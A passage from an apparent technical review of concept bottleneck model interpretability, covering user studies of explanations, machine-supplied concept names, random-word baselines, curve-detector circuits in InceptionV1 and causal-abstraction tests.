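People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoTree is the more revealing case because its second stage, a decision tree, is easy to read. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so they understood how a decision tree works. But when the researchers asked them to find the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's reasoning, they were 52.8% accurate, no better than guessing. The features were probably the obstacle, since participants had to judge whether a patch of one bird resembled a patch of another in the way that mattered.

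Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, these ratings barely correlated with the model's own similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), neither significantly different from zero. These p-values correspond to about ten data points, too few to show that the two kinds of similarity are unrelated.

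*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these questions because fine-grained ratings of a vague quality such as similarity vary greatly between people, and because HIVE hid the activation values that the models use. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. ProtoPNet's explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with heatmaps, scores and weights, and a ProtoTree can take up to ten steps. The participants were not birders, who might be better at judging whether two wing patterns match.

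People still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. Their preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations help them find errors.

### How many concepts can one person check?

Named concepts may be easier to judge than patches, but people make mistakes with them too. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided 125 participants into four groups. Three groups looked at photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they saw. The explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, as in a CBM with a linear head, so the marked concepts determined which of four scenes scored highest. The fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts, and guessed the model's answer from those.

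| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per image | Model's answer correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not asked | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even when they had only eight to check, and longer lists took more time and produced more misses. A person who disagrees with a concept score may therefore be wrong, so a fair check needs several people or an expert. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, far below the 112 that CBMs usually use for CUB.

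They also question whether the concepts are simpler than the classes they are used to predict. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of a standard image network and scored them by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common categories comparable. The median was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its species. Recognising the species may therefore be easier for such a network, so an extractor may learn to do that first.

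### Sparrows and suspicious emails

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of CBMs with users, which consisted of two studies with 705 participants in total. Earlier evidence was more limited. For example, Furby and colleagues tested CBMs in 2025 with lay users who played blackjack, with 13 users per group.

In the email study, 363 people judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was familiar, but its six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. In the bird study, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows using six visible features, such as a striped chest. Most people don't know these species, but the features are easier to see. The researchers used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

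Each participant classified ten items with one of four levels of support:

- no help;
- the model's answer;
- the answer and the six concepts, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if it had not;
- the same display with concepts that participants could switch on or off to see whether the answer changed.

The model was right about eight of the ten items, so a participant who always copied its answer would have scored 80%. Participants received no feedback.

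| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support improved accuracy on emails, with no significant difference between them. On birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. The best groups scored three points higher than simple copying would have. The comparison with no help on birds is less reliable than it looks because Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of that study's participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without help.

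### What people did when the model was wrong

An explanation is most valuable when the model makes a mistake. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% (p = 0.047). But the second group did not differ significantly from people who had no help, so the concepts seem only to have offset the harm of seeing a wrong answer.

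The concepts did not have this effect for birds. When the model was wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, 55% with only the model's answer and 50% with fixed concepts. These figures are calculated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy on items the model got right, and rounding makes each uncertain by four or five points. People with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but there was no sign that seeing the concepts helped people notice a wrong answer.

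The switches show more directly whether people notice wrong concepts, because participants were told to adjust the concepts until they matched their own view. In the bird study, participants switched 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, they switched 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. They could evidently tell wrong concepts from right ones to some extent, but they left most of the errors uncorrected. More than a third of the participants in each study never used the switches, so some errors may have remained because people didn't bother to correct them rather than because they didn't notice them.

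People judging birds were right in 88% of the cases in which they used the switches and 79% of the cases in which they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues left out people who never used the switches, accuracy on birds with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in another, so the difference may reflect how attentive people were rather than the effect of the switches. They reply that leaving out inactive people did not produce a similar gain for emails. However, attentive people may gain more from looking closely at a sparrow's chest than from rereading an email for its tone.

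When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds and 74% for emails. So a user who thinks the model has misjudged an email's "operational tone" may simply understand the term differently.

Seeing or editing the concepts did not significantly change people's overall trust in the model. Participants who used the switches agreed less than those who saw only the answer with one of eight statements, that the system performs better than a novice. An exploratory analysis of the bird study suggests that mistakes in fixed concepts made people less willing to follow a correct answer. The evidence is weak because the effect was not significant for fixed concepts alone, although it differed significantly between fixed and editable concepts (p = 0.042).

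### Better decisions with the wrong names

A feature can help people decide even if its name is wrong. Bogani and colleagues renamed some of CUB's concepts to make them easier for participants to understand. The extractor had learned "brown crown" from CUB's labels, but participants saw the name "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers. A concept for the colour of the nape (the back of the neck) became "warm-coloured eyebrow". So at least two of the six names described something other than what the extractor had learned to detect.

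These two features were also poor at detecting the attributes they were named for. On 59 test photographs of the two species, "brown crown" was correct in 50% of its detections, but 30 of the 59 birds had that label, so random detections would have been as accurate. The nape feature was correct in 41% of its detections, although 29 of the 59 birds had the label. People who saw these features still classified more birds correctly than people without help. The model's answer and the better features could explain that improvement, so it is weak evidence about whether each name was right.

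Users can also notice a wrong detection more easily than a wrong name. A user who sees "striped chest" listed for a bird with a plain chest can correct it at once. But if a feature named "thick beak" actually measures black plumage, she will see no error as long as the black birds she looks at have thick beaks.

Kim and colleagues asked people about predictions, Ramaswamy and colleagues about the contents of photographs, and Bogani and colleagues about the final classification. A direct test of whether people can verify features would show them a set of features, some with their correct names and some with names the researchers had swapped, and ask which names were false. The researchers would count both the false names people caught and the correct names they rejected. The photographs would have to include black birds with thin beaks, because a detector for thick beaks and a detector for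 black plumage would both respond to a raven.

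## Can features be trusted when a model supplies the names?

Human concept labels are expensive and most datasets have none, so many developers let other AI models supply the concept names, the labels or both. Some ask a language model for a list of concepts and train the extractor to detect them. Others look for features that a trained network already computes, then name them. In both cases, the user reads names that no person has matched to the features.

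### A language model writes the list

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an existing image network into a CBM in four steps:

1. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They delete answers that are longer than 30 characters or too similar to a class name or to another answer.
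2. They score every training image for every concept with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The score is the product of the image's embedding and the embedding of the concept's name. They drop concepts that score low even on their five best images.
3. For each concept, they train a weighted sum of the image network's outputs to rise and fall with CLIP's score across the training images. They keep the concept if the two patterns have a similarity of at least 0.45 on held-out images, a cutoff they chose by hand.
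4. They train a linear head in which each class has only 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

For CUB, they asked only about important features and got 211 concepts. The model used none of CUB's concept labels and identified 74.3% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

The checks in this pipeline compare one model's output with another's. If CLIP gives photos of ravens a high score for "thick beak" because the birds look like ravens, the new feature will learn to do the same and will pass the 0.45 test. GPT-3 can also propose concepts that no photograph shows. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports "loud music" among the concepts of label-free models.

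Their own pipeline replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence, and the pipeline drops concepts that never get a box. This ties each label to a place in the image. But the detector searches each photograph only for the concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If "thick beak" is on the raven's list but not the crow's, every crow gets the label "absent" for that concept, even if its beak is thick.

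### Find the features first, name them afterwards

The second approach usually relies on a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations a of a trained network and computes

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b_D) + b_E) and â = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h).

The first term makes the reconstruction â resemble a, and the second keeps most of the values in h at zero. Each value in h is a feature, and its column in W_D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Developers hope that each feature then responds to a single concept, though the training objective includes nothing about human concepts.

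In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained such an autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP puts images and text in the same space, so they named each feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words. A linear head on these features identified 72.9% of ImageNet photographs, almost as many as a linear classifier on CLIP's own embeddings (73.3%).

This method always picks the closest word, even if no word fits well. It named two features "bridges". The names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" when the researchers added longer phrases to the vocabulary, and "prague" and "lisbon" when they removed "bridge". In a user study, features far from every word also tended to respond to images with nothing obvious in common, so a large distance is a useful warning that a feature may not match a clear concept.

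One experiment does support the names, at least roughly. A model was trained on photographs in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, then tested on photographs without that link. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%. The names must have mostly separated birds from backgrounds correctly, although the experiment doesn't test finer distinctions such as beak shape.

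De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extend the approach to networks other than CLIP:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard features that rarely respond, as long as this hardly affects the network's predictions.
2. They show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten pictures that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't. Half of the second group closely resemble the first. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, which must not be a class name. The researchers merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
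3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, looking at 25 at a time.
4. They train a new concept layer on these labels and add a sparse linear head.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 concepts they found for CUB.

De Santis and colleagues include the third step because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what a feature does. The finished model therefore replaces the autoencoder's features with new detectors, trained to match what GPT-4.1 identifies in images when given the name. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis describes the aim as reading the minds of computer vision models. But if a name misdescribes a feature, the new detector learns the named concept instead of the original feature. This helps users who want each score to match its name, but it weakens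 any claim about what the original network had learned.

### Random words can classify birds

Tapli and colleagues already showed, using random strings, that high task accuracy can't validate machine-supplied names. Other experiments with random words support this result and help explain it.

CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text about each class, and an earlier method added descriptions written by GPT to those texts. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and matched the earlier method's accuracy. That accuracy is therefore not evidence that CLIP used the descriptions' meaning. The texts still contained the class names, so the result doesn't show that CLIP can recognise a class from random text alone.

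*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) ran a similar test on CUB with concepts as the features. It compared attributes written by GPT-3 with random concepts, each made of one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random ones gave the same species accuracy as the GPT-3 attributes, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

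Srivastava and colleagues explain mathematically why the number of concepts matters. Suppose an image network outputs d numbers, and a concept layer computes k weighted sums of them with random weights. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original numbers, a linear head on the k sums can approximate it with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

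where λ_max is the variance of the numbers in the direction in which they vary most. With d = 512, the bound falls by half at 256 random concepts, and the error vanishes at 512. Unlike the argument that two linear layers amount to one, this also covers concept lists too short to preserve everything.

Class labels can make nonsense concepts predict accurately, even when a model uses very few of them. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in the VLG-CBM pipeline with phrases such as "bird pizza". The resulting model came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The detector had searched for each phrase only in photographs of the species it was listed under, so learning to detect "bird pizza" was nearly the same as learning to recognise that species. When the researchers searched every photograph for every concept, accuracy fell for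 both real and random words.

Poorer concepts reduce accuracy more on some datasets than on others. De Santis and colleagues repeated their own pipeline with the openly available InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1. The new names were vaguer, and the concept scores predicted the new labels less well, with average AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.74 on CUB and from 0.89 to 0.71 on ImageNet. The AUCs for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured against labels from the same model that labelled the training images. With about five concepts per prediction, accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4% on CUB, but from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues conclude that good names and labels are critical to accuracy. They suggest that accuracy on CUB may not show how much worse the concepts are, because telling its classes apart takes less information, which makes leakage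 easier.

### Five concepts at a time

If long concept lists allow accurate predictions even when the concepts are meaningless, one response is to limit how many concepts each prediction can use. Srivastava and colleagues calculate the average number of concepts per class by dividing the number of non-zero weights in the head by the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at an average of five, few enough for a person to inspect. The table gives task accuracy at that limit. The first column of results is for a concept layer with random, untrained weights on top of a trained image network.

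| Dataset and image network | Random concept layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Under the limit, the random layer usually falls well behind. The exception is the last row, where random features beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. The ResNet-18 in that row had already learned to recognise the CUB species, so even random combinations of its outputs probably separate many of them. VLG-CBM leads in every row, but given the "bird pizza" result, its lead isn't evidence that the names are correct.

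Training the head with a limit on how many concepts it uses also makes explanations more accurate. Developers often show only the five most important concepts for a prediction, even when the head uses many more, so users can miss much of what decided the answer. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in CUB models trained without a limit. This changed 49% of predictions in the label-free CBM, and 81% and 98% in two other models with machine-supplied concepts.

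De Santis and colleagues count concepts separately for each image. They multiply each concept's score by its weight to get its contribution, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. Suppose the contributions to "raven" are 3.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 6.0. The count is four, because the first four add up to 5.7, or 95% of the total. They then average the counts over images and classes to get a figure for the whole model.

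With an average of five concepts, their own pipeline was more accurate with real names than with random words, but with ten or more the two were about equally accurate. This is fair evidence that the meaning of the names mattered when the model was limited to about five concepts, since GPT-4.1 had only the names to go on when it labelled images for the random version. It isn't evidence that each name is right, because GPT-4.1 can't label "bird pizza" consistently, and almost any visible distinction would make a better concept, including one that tracks plumage under the name "thick beak".

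Limiting the model to five concepts per prediction also does not keep out other information. MIT News reports that the limit prevents the model from using unknown or unwanted concepts, but De Santis and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, noting that models trained on random words still do far better than chance. Their CUB model also gives non-zero weights to 271 of its 278 concepts, so although a user may need to read only about five for one bird, they have to trust nearly all of them over time.

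### Machine labels and expert labels

CUB has human labels, so De Santis and colleagues could check GPT-4.1's labels against them. They tested 293 attributes on 25 images each.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with CUB's labels |
|---|---|
| 25 images at once and the concept's name | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 example images | 69.5% |
| One image at a time, plus the examples | 74.0% |

CUB's crowdworkers made many mistakes, which account for some of the disagreement. The improvement from one row to the next is easier to interpret, because the human labels are the same in every row. The most accurate method was too expensive for large datasets. It would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

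De Santis and colleagues also tested whether misleading examples could make the labels less accurate. They replaced five of the 25 example images for one concept with images that showed a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the first concept as present in 23.2% of images that showed only the second, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative images. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and they conclude that GPT-4.1 relies mainly on the concept's name. But the test included only 293 images that showed only the second concept, too few to rule out an effect of several percentage points.

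In a broader comparison, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of CBM that get their labels from vision-language models, including label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs, on three datasets with expert labels. Every model received the experts' list of concepts, so any fault came from how the models applied the names, not from the choice of names.

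They measured how well the scores predicted the expert labels, and checked for leakage and for scores that mixed several concepts. Their leakage test uses the concepts least related to the task, which should help little in predicting the answer. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the expert labels do, the scores must contain information that the labels don't.

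Machine labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts' labels, even though the concept descriptions came from experts. Many models predicted the right answer from poor concepts. Concept accuracy was also only weakly related to the other measures of quality, so a developer can't infer those from the labels alone. In one illustration, a model classifies a celebrity as male based on a necktie that isn't there, so the explanation is false even if the answer is correct.

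### How to score a name

A feature's name should predict which images activate the feature. To test the name, a researcher gives a second model (or a person) only the name and a set of images, and asks which images activate the feature. Precision is the share of the selected images that do activate it, and recall is the share of all the activating images that were selected.

Suppose a feature is active in 200 of 10,000 bird photographs. The numbers in the table are invented.

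| Proposed name | Images predicted | Of those, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red wing" | 50 | 48 | 96% | 24% |
| "Red plumage" | 220 | 190 | 86% | 95% |
| "Bird" | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 100% |

The name "red wing" has excellent precision because red wings nearly always activate the feature. But the feature also responds to red crowns and red bellies, which the name doesn't cover. If a two-stage model used this feature as its "red wing" concept, 152 of the feature's 200 detections would be of birds without red wings. The recall of the name is the precision of the concept score, so low recall is the more serious fault for anyone reading the score.

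The choice of test images can hide this fault. Suppose 45 of the 50 strongest activations come from red wings. A test that used only those 50 images would put the recall at 90% instead of 24%. De Santis and colleagues also show GPT-4.1 strong activations when they ask it to propose names, which favours names that are too narrow.

Testing a name on equal numbers of active and inactive photographs hides false predictions. "Red plumage" wrongly predicts that the feature is active in 30 of the 9,800 inactive photographs. A random sample of 200 inactive photographs would include fewer than one of these errors on average, so a test on 200 active and 200 inactive photographs would put the name's precision above 99% instead of 86%.

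High precision and recall on ordinary photographs can't show which of two concepts a feature tracks if the concepts always occur together, as the thick beak and black plumage of ravens do. *AnyBottle* (2026) points to automated methods that generate or edit images to tell such concepts apart, for example to check whether a feature tracks colour or shape. These methods take too many resources to run on a dictionary of thousands of features, so *AnyBottle* first selects the few dozen that a task needs. It still recommends that a person check the names, partly because a model may rely on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason.

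Some pipelines also use a language model to judge the names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has the model give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to tell classes apart and don't describe shortcuts such as the background. This can remove "loud music", which isn't visible, from a list. But "thick beak" would pass even if the feature behind it responded to the sky, because the model judges the described concept, not how the feature behaves.

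### Sensible names for an untrained network

A high naming score doesn't show that a network has learned anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure for naming and scoring the features gave results similar to those for trained models.

One objection is that the names may be correct even when the network's weights are random, because the network still receives structured input and passes some of that structure on. If a language model converts every occurrence of "Tuesday" into the same list of numbers, random layers will tend to produce similar activations for it, and an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday". An untrained image network could likewise contain a feature for red, because red and blue pixels have different input values. The naming score is then accurate, since it measures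 whether the name predicts the activations.

Averages may also hide a real difference. Trained networks could have features for abstract ideas while random networks have features for single words, yet both kinds might be equally easy to name. A result from language models may not hold for the image networks used in most CBMs.

These objections limit what the control shows, but it still shows that a naming score needs a baseline. If names for a trained network's features scored 0.80 on average and names for a random network's scored 0.75, a developer couldn't cite the 0.80 as evidence that training had produced human concepts. De Santis and colleagues' random-word test doesn't provide this baseline, because it changes the names but keeps the trained network.

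How much the baseline matters depends on the claim. A user who only wants a "red" score to track red plumage can accept a feature from an untrained network if it passes the tests for that concept. But a developer who claims that the names show what a network has learned needs to show that the same procedure fails, or does clearly worse, on an untrained network.

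## What would show that the extractor's computation is understandable?

If someone thickens the beak in a picture and the "thick beak" score rises, we learn something about what the score detects, but not how the extractor computes the score from the pixels. Similarly, people can check that a thermometer tracks temperature without knowing how it works.

Some uses don't require knowing how a feature is computed. A clinician who compares every tissue map with the scan, for example, doesn't need to know how the segmentation network produced the map. That knowledge matters more when nobody can check each output, or when the inputs may differ from the ones in the tests.

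Two extractors could give the same beak scores on every photograph of the 200 species in CUB but compute them differently. One might divide the depth of the beak by its length, and the other might recognise the species and look up its beak shape in a table. Someone who knew the two methods could predict how each would handle unfamiliar birds. The first would work on a new species but fail when the bird faces the camera, because the beak then looks short. The second would fail on species that aren't in its table.

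Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a score goes badly wrong on one photograph in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one of these failures. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 photographs. Deliberate manipulation is harder still to detect, because a developer can add a branch to the network that acts only on one artificial texture. Testing on ordinary photographs would not reveal the branch, however many were used, but a person who could account for every weight would find it.

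### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The fullest early attempt to explain a visual feature concerns InceptionV1, a network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Zoom In*, 2020) proposed studying such networks one feature at a time, along with the weighted connections between features, which they call circuits. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) then spent months on ten neurons in one layer. Each neuron responds to curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover most orientations. The network developed these neurons without being trained to detect curves.

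The researchers separated several claims that people treat as one when they call a neuron a curve detector: that curves themselves activate it, rather than something that often accompanies them; that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; and that it has no important second function.

To test the first claim, they generated images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. They also drew artificial curves and varied their radius, orientation and colour. Some simple drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average photograph did. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

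For the third claim, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The strongest activations came reliably from curves, but strong activations were rare. When each case was weighted by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output.

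The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and noisy images, and visualisations of what had activated the neuron did reveal faint curves that the labeller had missed. But they used the visualisations to overrule labels that the labeller had made blind, so this evidence is less independent than the rest.

### An algorithm in the weights

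All the tests so far concern behaviour. The curve work goes further because the team also used the network's weights to work out how it detects curves.

Before the network replaces negative values with zero, each curve neuron's value is a weighted sum of features in the layer below, taken over a 5 × 5 grid of positions. Some of those features are simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues plotted the 25 weights that connect one of these detectors to a curve neuron with the same orientation. The positive weights formed a curve, and the weights around it were negative or close to zero. The curve neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer arc. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. Curve neurons with other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

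A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose five positions lie along the arc, each with a weight of 1 for a piece of curve in the right orientation and −1 for one in the opposite orientation. A matching curve scores 5. A straight line that touches the arc at one position scores 1. A curve bent the other way scores −5, which becomes 0.

The team then tested this account by using it to set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, as described in *Curve Circuits* (2021). The network's neurons responded to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations approximately as the learned ones do. This is better evidence than a plausible description of the weights, because neurons built from a description that left out an essential step would have behaved differently.

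The replacement shows that the algorithm is enough to produce most of the behaviour, but it doesn't account for everything in the original. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they can't exclude a rare second cause of activation. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the learned neurons' activation by several standard deviations. The simple account, in which the neurons add up pieces of curve, would not predict this, so it is not a reliable guide to how they respond to manipulated images.

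### Does the explanation ever reach the bottom?

Explaining a curve detector by simpler curve detectors passes the question on to an earlier stage, which is also what critics object to in two-stage models. But here the earlier stages end at the image network's first layer, which works directly on pixels, so anyone can see what its weights respond to.

The number of steps need not become unmanageable either, because the chains of features leading to a single feature share parts. If every feature used ten features from the layer below, five layers would give 100,000 such chains. But the first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons, and a full account would have to explain each of them only once.

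That is still a lot of work. If a team needs three months for ten neurons, 1,056 neurons would take about 26 years. Cammarata and colleagues first expected to need a week for the curve family, but concluded that a complete investigation would fill a book. They reply that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance. A glance may be enough to learn roughly what a neuron does, but it would miss rare failures and hidden branches.

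A bigger obstacle is that some steps have no simple description. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately. The network sometimes mixes features that an earlier layer kept separate. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

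They also found higher-level circuits that do make sense. In one, which spans four layers, separate paths detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads and suppress each other. The network then combines the paths into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. But more direct connections bypass both paths, so this description covers only part of the computation.

Neurons may seem mixed partly because they are a poor choice of unit. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. An explanation in terms of these features could have more intelligible steps than one in terms of neurons, though someone would have to name each feature and test the name. A beak is much more complicated than a curve, so success in the early layers doesn't establish that every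 step towards a "thick beak" score will be intelligible.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Reading weights by eye takes judgement, so researchers have looked for a more formal test. The leading candidate is causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm, says which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and checks whether changing those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts.

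Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. Let L be the network and H the proposed algorithm. A mapping τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

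τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted change i. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

An example adapted from theirs has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The task is to answer "yes" if the pair x₁, x₂ and the pair x₃, x₄ are both equal or both unequal. An obvious algorithm works out whether x₁ = x₂, works out whether x₃ = x₄, and compares the two results. The network instead computes

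h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

It then sets a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, and outputs y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). The answer is "yes" if y is 0.

The researcher wants to know whether the network uses h₁ and h₂ to store the value of x₁ or the result of comparing x₁ with x₂. She first runs the network on a base input, 1, 1, 1, 0, for which the answer is "no". She then runs it on that input again, but replaces h₁ and h₂ with the values they take for a second input.

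| Proposal about h₁ and h₂ | Second input | Answer the proposal predicts | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They store whether x₁ = x₂ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| They store x₁ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the swap makes the first pair count as unequal. The second pair is unequal too, so the answer should become "yes", and it does. In the second row, changing x₁ to 0 should also make the first pair unequal. But h₁ and h₂ are 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and this proposal fails.

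Researchers repeat such swaps many times and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For a bird extractor, the proposed algorithm might compare the beak's depth with its length. If the value thought to represent depth is taken from the network's run on a raven and put into its run on a sparrow, the "thick beak" score should rise by a predictable amount. A successful swap is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the later layers use the value, not just that it can be read from the network.

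### A flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform a layer's activations, swap part of the result, and transform it back, rather than swapping single neurons. They train the transformation to make the network agree with the proposed algorithm. A flexible enough transformation might therefore create the agreement it is supposed to detect.

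Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if nothing restricts the transformation, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and can still produce every output, and that the network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to represent the algorithm's variables. The possible inputs must also be countable, as digital images are.

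The reason is clearest with the lookup extractor. If a layer's activations still differ for every photograph, a powerful transformation can in principle identify the photograph from them. It can then calculate the beak's depth and length itself and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to the required score. The researcher would conclude that the extractor measures beaks, although the transformation measured them.

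Their experiments found such transformations in practice. In one task, a language model has to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible transformation, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights. It was also high for small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a simpler task, which compares two pairs of vectors as in the example above, accuracy with a flexible transformation exceeded 80% for an untrained network.

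A common safeguard is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. For the largest language model in the experiments, with 410 million parameters, linear transformations came close to perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained, and they followed its real performance more closely than nonlinear ones did. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight lines in activation space, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear assumption appealing but can't justify it formally.

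The proof is less damaging than it sounds, because it shows only that a perfect transformation exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed at about 50% even with a flexible transformation, probably because the transformation was not powerful enough. When the researchers trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with other names, the match failed on the new names. A transformation that only memorises the training inputs tends to fail in this way.

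Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an old debate in philosophy. Philosophers noticed that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if any mapping between the two counts. Geiger and colleagues accept that loose rules for mappings can produce too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that we should judge these claims by how well they support generalisation and prediction.

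For a bird extractor, that suggests fitting the transformation on photographs of 150 species and testing it on the other 50. The researcher should also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained extractor, the same baseline used for judging naming scores.

### When several explanations pass

Even with strict rules, more than one explanation may succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR and had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

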